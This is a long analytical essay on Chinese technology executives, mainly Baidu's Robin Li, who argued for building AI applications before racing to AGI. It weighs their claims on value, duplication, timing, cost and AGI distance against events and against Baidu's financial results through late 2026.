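# Chinese technology executives who put AI applications before the race to AGI

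## The race to build models in China and five claims against joining it

Since 2023, several heads of Chinese technology companies have argued that their firms, or China as a whole, should put their effort into products that use AI rather than race to build ever stronger models. The best known are Robin Li of the search company Baidu, Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI and Pony Ma of the games and messaging group Tencent. They argued this while the leading American laboratories were spending heavily to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that equals people at nearly all intellectual work. The three men gave different reasons, some of which could be wrong even if others are right, and all three ran firms that trained their own models.

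### Models, applications and AGI

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defined a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The same model can draft a contract or write software, although nobody trained it specifically for either task. A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable of its time.

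Most of the computing for a new model usually goes into pretraining, the stage in which it learns from very large amounts of text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives unusually exact figures for one model. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, took 2.664 million hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the training. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU hours, and post-training, which adapts a pretrained model to instructions and particular tasks, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, the total was $5.576 million, about 96% of it for pretraining. This covers one successful run and excludes salaries and earlier experiments, so it is a poor guide to what it costs to become a company that can train such a model.

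Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, and suppliers usually bill for it by the token. An application is the product that a person or firm uses, such as a chatbot, an office agent or a robotaxi service.

AGI is the loosest of these terms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it from 0 to 100% with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. It also says that the criteria keep shifting as machines master tasks once thought to need a human mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that even this careful definition does not settle whether performing well in response to prompts is enough. This matters to a company because an AI that answers a graduate's exam questions would affect its business very differently from one that does the graduate's job unprompted.

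### Building a model or using someone else's

A firm that wants AI in its products can buy access to a model, adapt one or build its own. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out these options for governments, and most of its reasoning also applies to companies. The quickest option is to pay another company per token. This needs almost no hardware, but it sends the firm's data outside and makes the firm dependent on the supplier. A private copy of the supplier's model keeps the data in a controlled environment, but pays off mainly when use is heavy. The firm can also adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone may download. This costs far less than training from scratch and still leaves the firm in control of the result. Training from scratch gives the most control but can be ruinously expensive.

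Successful application makers do use other people's models. Fortune (2026) reported that when the coding start-up Cursor launched its Composer 2 service, users worked out that it ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A Cursor co-founder then conceded that the company should have mentioned this from the start.

Companies train their own models for control and because they can rent out a good one, as Tencent does by letting Chinese enterprises adapt its Hunyuan model on its cloud. Chinese firms in 2023 also had a reason that American firms lacked. American AI services were not available in China, according to Bloomberg's *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months*, so a Chinese company that wanted to rent a strong model had to wait for another Chinese company to build one.

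### How the race began

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Colville's *Hundred Model War* recounts that by March 2023 an unnamed Chinese entrepreneur had told a podcast that everyone agreed China needed its own big model. The entrepreneur's remarks contain one of the earliest uses in print of the phrase "Hundred Model War". The entrepreneur expected a few strong models to survive the competition.

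Counts of Chinese models soon passed 100. Reuters' *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources* reports a speech in which Robin Li cited a third-party count of 79 large language models in June 2023 and 238 in October. Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice president, spoke of more than 130 by July, according to MalaysiaNow (2023), and TechNode (2025) puts the figure at over 300 by the end of the year. These counts are not fully consistent, and they overstate how many models were competitive. Government statisticians judged in March 2024 that only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. Colville found that many models were close copies of one another, down to the layout of their web pages. Another entrepreneur in Colville's account said companies feared looking inactive if they had nothing to show.

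Investors bet on a handful of start-ups that became known as "AI tigers". Jiang reported in *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'* that the label first covered Baichuan, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. With StepFun and 01.AI they became the "Six Tigers", each worth more than $1 billion by 2024. Much of their money came from large internet companies that were building rival models. According to TechNode's profiles, Alibaba led a $600 million funding round for MiniMax, and both Alibaba and Tencent invested in Zhipu and Baichuan.

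The three firms at the centre of the argument entered this race from very different positions.

Baidu runs China's leading search engine. In 2022, advertising brought in 74.7 billion of its 123.7 billion yuan ($17.9 billion) in revenue, and most of the rest came from cloud computing and the video service iQIYI (Baidu, 2023). The company was early to release a chatbot, launching Ernie Bot in March 2023, and claimed more than 100 million users by the end of that year (Lim, 2025).

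Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, began assembling the start-up 01.AI in March 2023 to sell companies models tailored to their industries. By November it had more than 100 staff and a valuation above $1 billion. Its open-weight model Yi-34B had just ranked first among pretrained base models on a public leaderboard, and Lee was planning a larger model to benchmark against OpenAI's GPT-4.

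Tencent sells games, advertising, payments and cloud services, much of it through Weixin and its overseas version, WeChat. The two apps had 1.31 billion monthly users combined at the end of 2022, and the company's revenue that year was 554.6 billion yuan ($79.6 billion), according to Tencent (2023). Tencent released its Hunyuan model in September 2023, after Baidu and others had released theirs.

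### DeepSeek gives a model away

DeepSeek was not one of the six tigers. It released DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on par with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, and released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that R1 is open-weight but not fully open source, because DeepSeek did not release the training data.

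A firm using R1 still needed computers to run it, or could pay DeepSeek $2.19 per million tokens of output, but it no longer had to pay for pretraining. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that within four weeks Tencent was testing DeepSeek's model for searches in Weixin, although it had its own model, Hunyuan, and that the carmaker Great Wall Motor and the leading telecoms companies were building DeepSeek's model into their products. Baidu said it would add the model to its search engine, and the electric-car maker BYD also planned to use it, according to Fortune (2025).

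This strengthened the case against racing more than anything before it, because companies have less reason to train a model if they can download a similarly strong one for free. But a training run costing under $6 million also made the race look cheaper to enter than most people had supposed, and companies kept entering. KrASIA's *China's "AI tigers" return to the ring* reported that four of the six tigers were competing again with new models by the summer of 2025. In October 2026, *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) put the best Chinese models four months behind the best American ones, down from seven months at the start of the year.

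### The five claims

Arguments for putting applications first usually mix several claims together. Five of them need separating, because different evidence bears on each.

According to the value claim, most of the economic value of AI arises in applications, not in models or chips. A robotaxi passenger, for example, pays for a ride and does not care which model steers the car. Li was still using robotaxis as his example in November 2026, when he divided AI into chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications and said its final value lay in applications, according to 东方财富网's *百度集团董事长李彦宏：AI的最终价值在应用层* (2026). But an application can be very useful to its customers while its maker pays most of the revenue to the model's supplier, so a company cannot tell from usefulness alone where the profit will be.

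The duplication claim is that it wastes resources for many firms to each train a similar foundation model. Li said in 2023 that he had seen city governments buy chips and train general models from scratch when they could have adapted existing ones. The claim is about waste across society, and any one of the 238 builders may still have had good business reasons to train its own model. The claim also assumes that someone could tell in advance which efforts were redundant, but a planner who had cut the Chinese field to ten well-known developers in 2023 might easily have cut DeepSeek.

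The timing claim is that a firm loses little by reaching a technology slightly later than its rivals. Pony Ma gave the standard illustration at Tencent's shareholder meeting in May 2023, when he said that over the long run it had not mattered much whether the light bulb arrived a month sooner. Deng and Jiang, in *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*, also quote him calling AI a once-in-a-century opportunity in the same remarks. The claim is easy to accept for a delay of a month but harder to accept for one of two years, because in that time users form habits and engineers choose employers.

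The cost claim is that a given firm cannot earn back what it spends on training frontier models. Zhipu, for example, took in 724 million yuan in 2025 and spent 3.18 billion on research and development, about 4.4 times its revenue, according to *AI六小虎的分水岭* by the investor 凌霄 (2026). One year of losses does not prove the claim, since young companies often lose money on purpose, and by early August 2026 investors had pushed Zhipu's shares about 835% above their January issue price. Whether the claim holds also depends on the firm, because Tencent can bear spending that would bankrupt a start-up. Of the five claims, this one was closest to Lee's situation in January 2025, when he gave up pretraining models with a trillion parameters.

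The last claim, the AGI-distance claim, is that AGI is too far off, or too vague a goal, to guide a company's plans. A forecast of AGI at some point in the 2030s, with no agreed definition, doesn't help a hospital software company decide whether to hire fifty engineers this year. Fast progress can make the objection about distance obsolete within a few years, but people may still disagree about what counts as AGI however strong the models become.

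| Executive | Claim he leaned on most | What his firm was doing about models |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | Value and duplication | Had released Ernie 4.0 a month before he called repeated model-building a waste |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Cost | Turned to smaller, faster models when it gave up the largest |
| Pony Ma, Tencent | Timing | Was developing Hunyuan when he made the light-bulb remark |

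### What the claims do not imply

None of the arguments in the table depends on when AGI will arrive. An executive who expects AGI within three years may still decline to race for it, because she thinks her company would lose to rivals with far more money and that an open-weight model nearly as good as the winner's will follow within months. The first worry is realistic. American AI start-ups raised more than $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026, and Chinese ones raised barely a tenth as much, according to Boston Consulting Group figures that Yap cites. Another executive may think AGI is a century away and still train frontier models because customers pay for the current ones.

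In other pairs of claims, too, one can be true while the other is false. Applications may hold most of the value even if a company with a large cloud business can recover its training costs by renting out its model. A country may waste money on its hundredth model even though its builder makes a profit. A firm may lack the money to start early even if starting late is expensive.

All five claims depend on someone else continuing to train good models and offer them on acceptable terms to firms that build on them. A single company can reasonably count on that, but China as a whole could not unless it was willing to rely on foreign models, and in 2023 the leading American services were not offered there. So an argument that persuades Baidu's shareholders may fail as advice to the country, and the executives did not always say which audience they had in mind.

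People who call for slowing AI down on safety grounds think stronger models are dangerous whoever builds them, and they want rivals to slow down as well. An executive who puts applications first has no such objection to a rival's progress, and profits from it if the rival publishes the weights. Li did not want AI to spread more slowly either. Deng (2023) reported in *Chinese tech companies’ frenzy over AI large language models* that in November 2023 he asked the government for policies that would bring more AI applications to market.

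Denying that AGI is possible is a separate claim about what machines can ever do, and even the AGI-distance claim does not go nearly that far. A company can also put applications first and still build models. Li said on 12 November 2026 that Baidu would keep investing in a next generation of more advanced foundation models, alongside models optimised for applications (可杨, 2026, *百度发布两款文心应用模型 李彦宏：会坚持“模体并行、协同进化”理念*).

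## Robin Li's argument that value lies in applications

When Li promised in November 2026 to keep building foundation models, he had spent three years telling others not to build them. In 2023 he talked mostly about waste, and by 2025 mostly about which part of the AI industry ought to create the most value. Between those years, he told Baidu's staff things about models that are hard to reconcile with either argument.

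### The speeches, 2023 to 2025

On 15 November 2023, Li told a forum in Shenzhen that constantly redeveloping foundation models was an enormous waste of social resources. Reuters quoted him likening a large language model to an operating system and saying that developers would have to rely on a limited number of models. The South China Morning Post (2023) quoted him as saying, "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models." By AI-native he meant products that only a large model makes possible, much as smartphones made WeChat possible. He thought nobody in China or the United States had yet built the best AI-native applications.

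Li also doubted that latecomers could build good models. He said that companies and cities hoarding chips would end up with models that had too few parameters and too little training data to show "emergent abilities", such as picking up a new task from a few prompts. Most open Chinese models at the time had between 6 and 13 billion parameters, compared with the 175 billion the newspaper gave for ChatGPT. Li added that since August developers had sent more requests to Ernie than to the other 200 models combined. According to Sun (2024), in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*, he repeated the charge of waste in Beijing that December and told companies to judge a model by its effect on their core business figures.

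At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Li said that "super capable" applications mattered more than "super applications", whose makers care only about daily users. His example was a model that handled express delivery orders in 19 seconds instead of three minutes (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). He warned developers about a "super application trap", the belief that only a product with a billion daily users counts as a success (新浪科技, 2024, *直击WAIC 丨 李彦宏:“超级能干”的应用比10亿DAU的“超级应用”更重要*).

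At Baidu's developer conference in Wuhan on 25 April 2025, Li said that "without practical applications, neither advanced chips nor sophisticated models hold value," according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model* (2025). He also launched two new Ernie models there.

In a speech on 13 November 2025, Li described the AI industry as having been an upright pyramid in which chips, at the bottom, took most of the value, while models and applications each took less than the layer below (环球网, 2025). He called this unhealthy and unsustainable, and said it was why markets suspected a bubble. In a healthy industry, he said, models would produce ten times the value that chip makers earned, and applications a hundred times. He said the pyramid was already turning over.

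### What the value claim assumes

Li never laid out the reasoning step by step, but his speeches between them supply four steps:

- Models become cheap.
- Models become interchangeable, so the maker of an application can switch suppliers.
- Users pay for a result and don't much care which model produced it.
- Profit therefore moves to whoever owns the use, meaning the firm that the customer actually deals with.

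Li had good evidence that models were becoming cheap. In February 2025 he said inference costs could fall by more than 90% in 12 months (Fan, 2025, *No time for domestic AI to rest on laurels*). In Wuhan that April, Baidu cut the price of Ernie 4.5 Turbo by 80%, to 0.8 yuan ($0.11) per million tokens of input and 3.2 yuan per million of output. Baidu said this was 40% of the price of DeepSeek-V3.

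But lower token prices don't necessarily mean lower total spending. If the price falls by 90% and customers use ten times as many tokens, suppliers take in the same amount as before. Sriram and Mo report in *China’s Baidu says DeepSeek success inspired open source move* that Ernie received 1.65 billion daily requests in December 2024, up from 600 million in August. At that pace requests would grow about twentyfold in a year, though requests are not tokens and four months is a short period to extrapolate from. Still, falling prices alone would not have moved money away from the model makers.

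Li contradicted himself on whether large models are interchangeable. In September 2024 he answered questions from staff in a talk that leaked to the Chinese press, and Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) has a full translation. When one questioner cited the view that no barriers remained between large models, Li disagreed. He said developers guess what the public tests will ask and prepare for it, so scores look close while the gap in real use stays large, and he expected that gap to widen. In his view, a company that could always stay even six months ahead might hold 70% of the market while a competitor held 20% or 10%.

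A supplier with 70% of the market can charge application makers a good part of what they earn, so its product is not a commodity. If Li's forecast to his staff had come true, much of the profit would have stayed with the companies that make the models.

Events since then mostly support his other view. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the talk, and Baidu put it into its own search engine. In Wuhan, Li still insisted that models differed, complaining that DeepSeek's model handled only text and made too much up. By May 2026, though, he was saying that the AI products attracting attention did not depend on any single model, according to TechNode (2026). That November, Baidu formally launched a marketplace for tokens from many suppliers, according to 财经网's *百度世界2026* (2026).

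The safest of the four steps is the claim that users pay for results. A courier company wants its orders processed and has no reason to care about the model. But this only determines how much money comes in, not how the firms involved divide it. Suppose the courier pays 10 yuan for a batch of orders and the application maker pays 6 of that to a model supplier. If three other models would do the job equally well, the application maker can bargain the supplier down to perhaps 1 yuan and keep 9. If three other application makers would also do the job equally well, the courier can bargain down the 10 yuan it pays, leaving the application maker with very little.

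In that second case the courier keeps the gain. Li described something similar in Dubai in February 2025, when he said that hundreds of thousands of business customers were getting the same outcomes at a tenth of the previous cost. If that is accurate, it is a large benefit to society, but the saving goes to the customers and could be just as large if every firm selling them the software were losing money.

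### Who owns the use

Li's argument therefore depends on application makers being hard to replace. His favourite precedents were smartphone applications. *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’* (Confino, 2023) reports that he cited Uber and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, as applications that grew into major companies. Cheap phones do little to protect such companies from rivals. Riders go where the drivers are and viewers go where the videos are, so a rival with slightly better software struggles to attract them.

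A tool that processes delivery orders lacks this protection because it works just as well for a firm whose competitors use something else. When Li told developers in Shanghai to stop chasing a billion users, he gave sensible advice about being useful, but he also steered them away from the feature that had let his examples keep their profits.

In a Wuhan speech reported by TechNode (2025), Li also acknowledged that better models let developers build more but can make an application redundant once the model can do the same job unaided. He advised developers to choose a suitable use, match a model to it and learn some fine-tuning, a form of post-training. This would help a developer start well but offers less protection later, because competitors and the company that makes the model can follow the same steps.

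In May 2026 Li went further and predicted that software would become disposable. He said writing code was becoming so cheap that people might generate a program for a single task and then discard it. He expected this to bring the software industry a new phase of growth. It's hard to see who besides the companies selling AI tokens would earn a lasting margin on programs that users can regenerate when needed.

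The last step of Li's argument works well for one kind of firm, a platform that sends customers to applications. Li told his staff in September 2024 that agents, programs that use tools and carry out tasks with some independence, were so easy to build that developers were creating tens of thousands a week on Baidu's platform. Nobody can browse that many, but hundreds of millions of people use Baidu's apps every day, especially search, and Li said this made Baidu the company best placed to match them with the right agent. If he is right, the platform owns the use, and most of the developers he was urging to build applications would be competing with one another for its traffic.

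Li said that chips had taken most of the value, and that applications should create a hundred times as much as chip makers earn. But the value a company creates is different from the income it earns. If the pyramid's ratio of 1 to 10 to 100 described income, applications would receive 90% of the industry's earnings and chips less than 1%. If the ratio describes usefulness, application makers could go bankrupt even after meeting the target.

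A weaker version of the pyramid is surely right. If customers never got more out of AI than its chips cost, they would eventually stop paying, and orders for chips would stop too. But this only shows that AI must be worth more to customers than its chips cost. Nothing in Li's reported reasoning shows that it must be worth ten or a hundred times more. According to 李信马 (2026), in *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？*, Robin Li accepted a year later that selling tokens still earned more than selling applications, but he called this a passing stage.

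### Operating systems and electricity

Li's comparison of models with operating systems supports his claim about duplication, since only a few companies make operating systems, many programs run on them, and it would be foolish for every city to write its own. It supports his claim that value lies in applications much less well, because the owner of a dominant operating system can be one of the most profitable companies in the world. Li reminded his staff in 2024 that someone who buys a computer with Windows installed pays Microsoft for it. The owner of an operating system can also build a popular program's function into the system, which is close to the danger Li later described in Wuhan.

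By November 2026 Li was calling AI the new electricity and the organisation that uses it the new factory. The analogy supports his claim that value lies in applications. A factory owner doesn't care which power station supplied the current, and Li's point was that a new motor brings little benefit until the owner redesigns the factory around it. But the analogy doesn't support his claim about duplication, because a second power station adds power and competition between generators helps keep prices low.

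The better comparison probably depends on the task. An application that summarises meetings can run on any of a dozen models, and its maker can buy tokens much as a factory buys electricity. Switching models is also easier than switching operating systems ever was, since most models take in and return text, whereas a program written for Windows has to be rewritten to run elsewhere. But an application for the hardest programming work may need the best model available, and that model's supplier can charge more for it.

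### How wasteful the hundred models were

In making the duplication claim, Li assumed that one model can serve many applications, so developers need only a few models, and that latecomers' models would be worse than the existing ones. He also assumed that the money and chips would do more good elsewhere.

That one model can serve many applications doesn't show that the market would work well with only a few models. There are few operating systems partly because programs written for one don't run on the others, so users and developers gather on the same one. That pressure hardly exists among models. Tokens also became cheap in large part because model makers competed. Baidu advertised its April 2025 prices as a fraction of DeepSeek's, and it might have had less reason to cut them if China had settled on a handful of closed models in 2023. Li's claim that value lies in applications therefore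 relies on some of the same competition that he criticizes as wasteful duplication.

Li's doubts about latecomers were fair for the cases he had in mind, since a city that trained a small general model from scratch in 2023 was unlikely to get anything better than what it could already rent. But he could not have known which latecomers would matter, and he acknowledged this after DeepSeek's success, telling an audience in Dubai that "Innovation can't be planned." He added that someone might eventually find a shortcut that trains a model for $6 million, but only after spending billions to learn which way was right.

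This is close to an argument in favour of duplication. It is compatible with Li's criticism if he meant only to condemn copying, and many of the models of 2023 were near copies of one another. Ten teams may find something that one would have missed if they try different methods, but if they all follow the same published recipe, they will mostly just spend ten times the money. But Li's remarks in Dubai suggest that no government could have known in advance which teams would experiment and which would copy.

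Li counted the models but did not say how much money was wasted. As a rough estimate, if each of the 238 models had cost the $5.6 million or so that DeepSeek reported for V3's training run, the total would be $1.3 billion, less than a third of Baidu's revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Most models from 2023 were far smaller than V3, although training to a given quality cost more then. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed runs and computing centres, and the centres may well have been the largest expense. A centre that stands idle is a waste, but its owner can recover some of the money by using it to run other people's models.

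### Baidu kept training

Li spoke in Dubai three weeks after the release of DeepSeek's R1, when many people had begun to ask whether anyone still needed to spend so much on AI. He argued for spending more. Lim reported him saying that "you just cannot stop investing" while technology was moving this fast, and that a company had to invest to stay at the very front. According to Reuters' *Baidu CEO says more AI spend still needed despite DeepSeek*, he added that models smarter than everyone else's require more computing.

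Baidu accordingly launched Ernie 4.5 and a reasoning model, X1, in March 2025, followed by the cheaper Turbo versions in April. When Li presented his pyramid that November, Baidu also unveiled new chips, and he promised to keep investing in more cutting-edge models, according to Fan (2025) in *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips*. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters that understands and generates text, images, video and audio. Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview followed in November 2026.

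Baidu would not have built these models if it thought models hardly mattered, but some of their design choices reflect a concern with use. Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 so that one pretraining run produced a family of smaller models inside the large one. Customers who are short of memory or time can run one of the smaller models, which Baidu doesn't have to pretrain separately. Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview has 280 billion parameters but activates only 14 billion, or 5%, for each token, so it takes much less compute to run than its full size suggests.

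### From closed models to open weights

Li changed his mind about whether to give models away. In April 2024 he told staff that open models had little significance. He said that those on the market were mostly small and that nobody had tested them at scale. Meta developed most of its open model, Llama, itself, so Llama did not improve through outside contributions as Linux had. A closed model could earn money, he argued, and only a company that earned money could afford enough chips and talent. Liu (2024) reports in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says* that he also told entrepreneurs in the same speech that their core strength lay in applications.

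That July, Li also argued that a closed model is stronger than an open one of the same size, so an open model needs more parameters to match it, which makes it more expensive to run and slower to answer. He still saw a place for open models in research and teaching.

Li's best argument, made in the September talk, was that commercial models leave fewer chips idle. He said that the processors running Ernie were more than 90% busy because many customers shared the model. A firm that downloads an open model has to run it on its own machines, which may stand idle for most of the day. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, each useful hour costs $2.22 when it works 90% of the time and $20 when it works 10% of the time.

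This is a good argument against running a model yourself when you have little use for it, but not against open weights in general. A cloud company can host an open model for thousands of customers and keep its processors just as busy. DeepSeek was soon selling access to R1 by the token while also letting anyone download it.

Li softened his stance on open release in Dubai on 11 February 2025, when he said that opening a technology spreads it faster because people become curious enough to try it. A week later he told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much open release can help adoption. Reuters described public adoption of Baidu's Ernie as limited. Fortune (2025) noted that chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot had overtaken Ernie in popularity, and that developers paid more attention to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models.

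On 30 June 2025 Baidu released the weights of ten Ernie 4.5 models, the largest with 424 billion parameters. The licence is Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use (TechNode, 2025). The Decoder called the release a major reversal.

Li gave up his view of adoption. He did not need to retract his remarks about idle processors, and Baidu went on selling hosted access to its models. But the release brought the company's conduct closer to his claim that value lies in applications than it had been in 2024. A firm that expects to earn its money from models has good reason to keep them closed, while one that expects to earn it from applications and cloud services can afford to give its model away, and gains if this forces down its rivals' prices. Analysts quoted in SiliconANGLE's *China’s Baidu declares war on OpenAI and others* (2025) thought the release would force prices down by turning strong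 models into a commodity and undercutting the fees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Few model builders, with Baidu among them

Li's statements about training can be read as consistent if he believed that a few companies, including Baidu, should build foundation models and everyone else should build on top of them. In Shenzhen he called for a limited number of models and pointed out how heavily developers used Baidu's. In April 2024 he explained how closed models would pay for themselves and urged entrepreneurs to build applications. His advice never to stop investing also fits this reading, if he meant it for companies already leading in the field.

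This is probably the fairest reading of Li, and it answers the easy charge of hypocrisy. It doesn't justify his claim about widening gaps between models, and it raises the question of who decides which companies belong among the few. In 2023 Li judged models by how much they were used, and by his figures Ernie easily passed that test. By early 2025, developers were turning to Qwen and DeepSeek, and a Baidu shareholder could reasonably have asked whether Ernie had become one of the redundant models Li had complained about.

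A better defence is that Baidu can tune its own model to its search engine, cloud business and agents, and avoids depending on a competitor for something so important. But any company with large products of its own could say the same, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which all trained their own models.

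## Whether applications earned more than models, to late 2026

Li's pyramid left it unclear whether applications would earn more money than chips and models or only be more useful. Baidu's accounts offer some evidence about earnings, because they list AI application revenue separately from cloud computing revenue. Baidu published its third-quarter 2026 results on 16 November.

### Baidu's third quarter of 2026

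Baidu took in 30.8 billion yuan ($4.6 billion), 1% less than a year earlier, and made a net profit of 1.4 billion yuan, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). About 6 billion yuan of the revenue came from the video service iQIYI. The lines that matter most in the remaining 25 billion are these, in billions of yuan:

| Revenue line | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
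|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | none |
| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 2.4 | −15% |
| Total of these AI lines | 9.6 | 13.2 | +37% |
| Online marketing | 15.3 | 11.9 | −22% |

Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure business rents computing power and models to other companies. Its applications line includes the document library Baidu Wenku and the storage service Baidu Drive. AI-native marketing is advertising that uses AI agents and digital presenters. Baidu seems to count this revenue in online marketing as well, since the 2.4 billion yuan from AI-native marketing and the 9.4 billion it reported for its traditional business add up to the online marketing total, allowing for rounding.

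Baidu's AI business grew by 3.6 billion yuan in a year. Cloud infrastructure grew by 4 billion, applications did not grow, and AI-native marketing shrank by 0.4 billion. All of the growth therefore came from layers that Li's pyramid places below applications.

It's harder to tell how much of the growth came from models and how much from plain computing. Revenue from renting out AI chips rose 191%. Revenue from token sales to outside customers on Qianfan, Baidu's model platform, rose 1,159%, but Baidu didn't give the amount, so it may still be small.

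Applications also grew little the year before, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the flat year. Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss* gives 2025 growth rates, from which the 2024 figures can be calculated. Over the two years, Baidu's quarterly revenue from cloud infrastructure rose from about 3.2 billion yuan to 8.2 billion, and its revenue from applications rose from about 2.5 billion to 2.6 billion.

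Baidu's AI-native marketing business shows how a single growth rate can mislead. It grew 262% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, when Baidu was calling it a second growth curve, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). A year later it was shrinking. Cloud revenue could disappoint in the same way.

Baidu said the share of Wenku's and Drive's daily users who used AI features had risen by 60.7%, according to Phoenix Finance's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026). Subscribers may well have found the products more useful, but their total payments to Baidu for them did not rise.

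### Revenue and profit

Baidu's cloud revenue was less profitable than the advertising revenue it replaced. Excluding iQIYI, Baidu kept 39.4% of its revenue after direct costs, down from 47.3% a year earlier, and its adjusted operating profit fell 24% to 1.69 billion yuan. Phoenix Finance explains that a cloud company must buy chips, build data centres and pay for electricity before it can sell more computing, while an established advertising business can sell another advertisement at little extra cost.

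Baidu did not publish the profit on its cloud business, but a rough estimate is possible. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低* (2026) puts the gross margin on Baidu's search advertising at over 70%. At 70%, the 3.4 billion yuan fall in advertising revenue would have cut gross profit by about 2.4 billion. Gross profit outside iQIYI fell by only about 1.8 billion, so the extra 4 billion of cloud revenue would have contributed 0.6 billion, a margin of 15%. The cloud margin would be 6% if advertising earned a margin of 60%, and 23% if it earned 80%. Baidu was also paying more for traffic, so the cloud margin may be somewhat higher than these estimates.

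Baidu's applications might already earn more gross profit than its cloud business, on less than a third of the revenue, which would partly support Li's case. At a gross margin of 60%, which is only a guess, applications would have brought in about 1.6 billion yuan in gross profit, compared with 1.2 billion for the whole cloud line at 15%. But the applications line isn't growing, so its profit cannot make up for the advertising profit that Baidu is losing.

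Cloud also needs a lot of money up front. Baidu's capital expenditure excluding iQIYI was 7.3 billion yuan in the quarter, more than twice the 3.4 billion of a year earlier, while its operations brought in only 2.6 billion in cash. Phoenix Finance calculated that Baidu's bank loans had doubled since the end of 2025 to about 51 billion yuan. Baidu was borrowing to build infrastructure while Li was telling others that the value lay in applications. It can carry this debt, since it held 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments. The day after the results, Li told a business summit in Shenzhen that AI was turning companies like his from asset-light businesses into asset-heavy ones, according to The Paper's *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期* (2026).

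The cloud business may become more profitable. On the earnings call, Baidu said its three largest customers for rented AI chips had all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed in 2026, one for six times as long as before. Li said the investment was paying back faster. These details come from *AI业务收入占比又过半* (2026), a sponsored article on Caixin's website for which Baidu supplied the data.

According to the same article, Li believes customers used to want computing mainly for training and now want it equally for inference. Inference happens when people use applications, so part of Baidu's cloud revenue is money that application makers earned from their products and then paid to Baidu. Training demand comes from companies that build or adapt models. Li called much of that work a waste in 2023, but by 2026 Baidu was earning money from it.

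### How AI answers displace search advertising

Baidu's most widely used AI application is its search engine, which doesn't appear under "AI applications". The search engine makes its money from advertising, and AI seems to be reducing that revenue.

A search engine such as Baidu shows paid links near its results, and the advertiser pays when someone clicks on one. If a model writes a complete answer at the top of the page, many users find what they want sooner and leave without clicking. Suppose that 1,000 searches used to bring 40 paid clicks at 2 yuan each, or 80 yuan. If the written answer satisfies a quarter of the people who would have clicked, the same searches bring in 60 yuan, and Baidu also has to pay for the computing used to write 1,000 answers.

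Baidu partly accepts this account. It blamed the fall in AI-native marketing on the economy, changing competition, and its own decision to put user experience ahead of short-term income while it rebuilds search around AI. It did not say how much each contributed.

The user numbers suggest that AI answers are not the main cause of the fall in advertising. The Baidu app had 708 million monthly users in September 2025 and 604 million in September 2026, and 40 million of the loss came after the second quarter. Analysts had expected about 700 million, according to 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). Online marketing revenue per monthly user fell 9%, from about 21.6 yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 19.7 yuan a year later, while the number of users fell 15%. The loss of users therefore accounts for more of the 22% drop in online marketing revenue than lower revenue per user does.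 This is approximate, because some advertising revenue comes from outside the app.

快马财媒 thinks the users went to AI chatbots. It cites a ranking by the data firm QuestMobile in which ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao came next, and Baidu's agent for office work was tenth. The ranking doesn't show whether individual users switched apps, but it helps explain Baidu's problem. Holding back AI answers to protect its advertisements gives people another reason to use Doubao, while providing them keeps more of Baidu's users but earns it less from them.

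That also makes the 22% fall a poor measure of what AI search cost Baidu. The fall should be compared with what would have happened if Baidu had kept its old results page while its rivals offered answers. Baidu might have lost even more that way.

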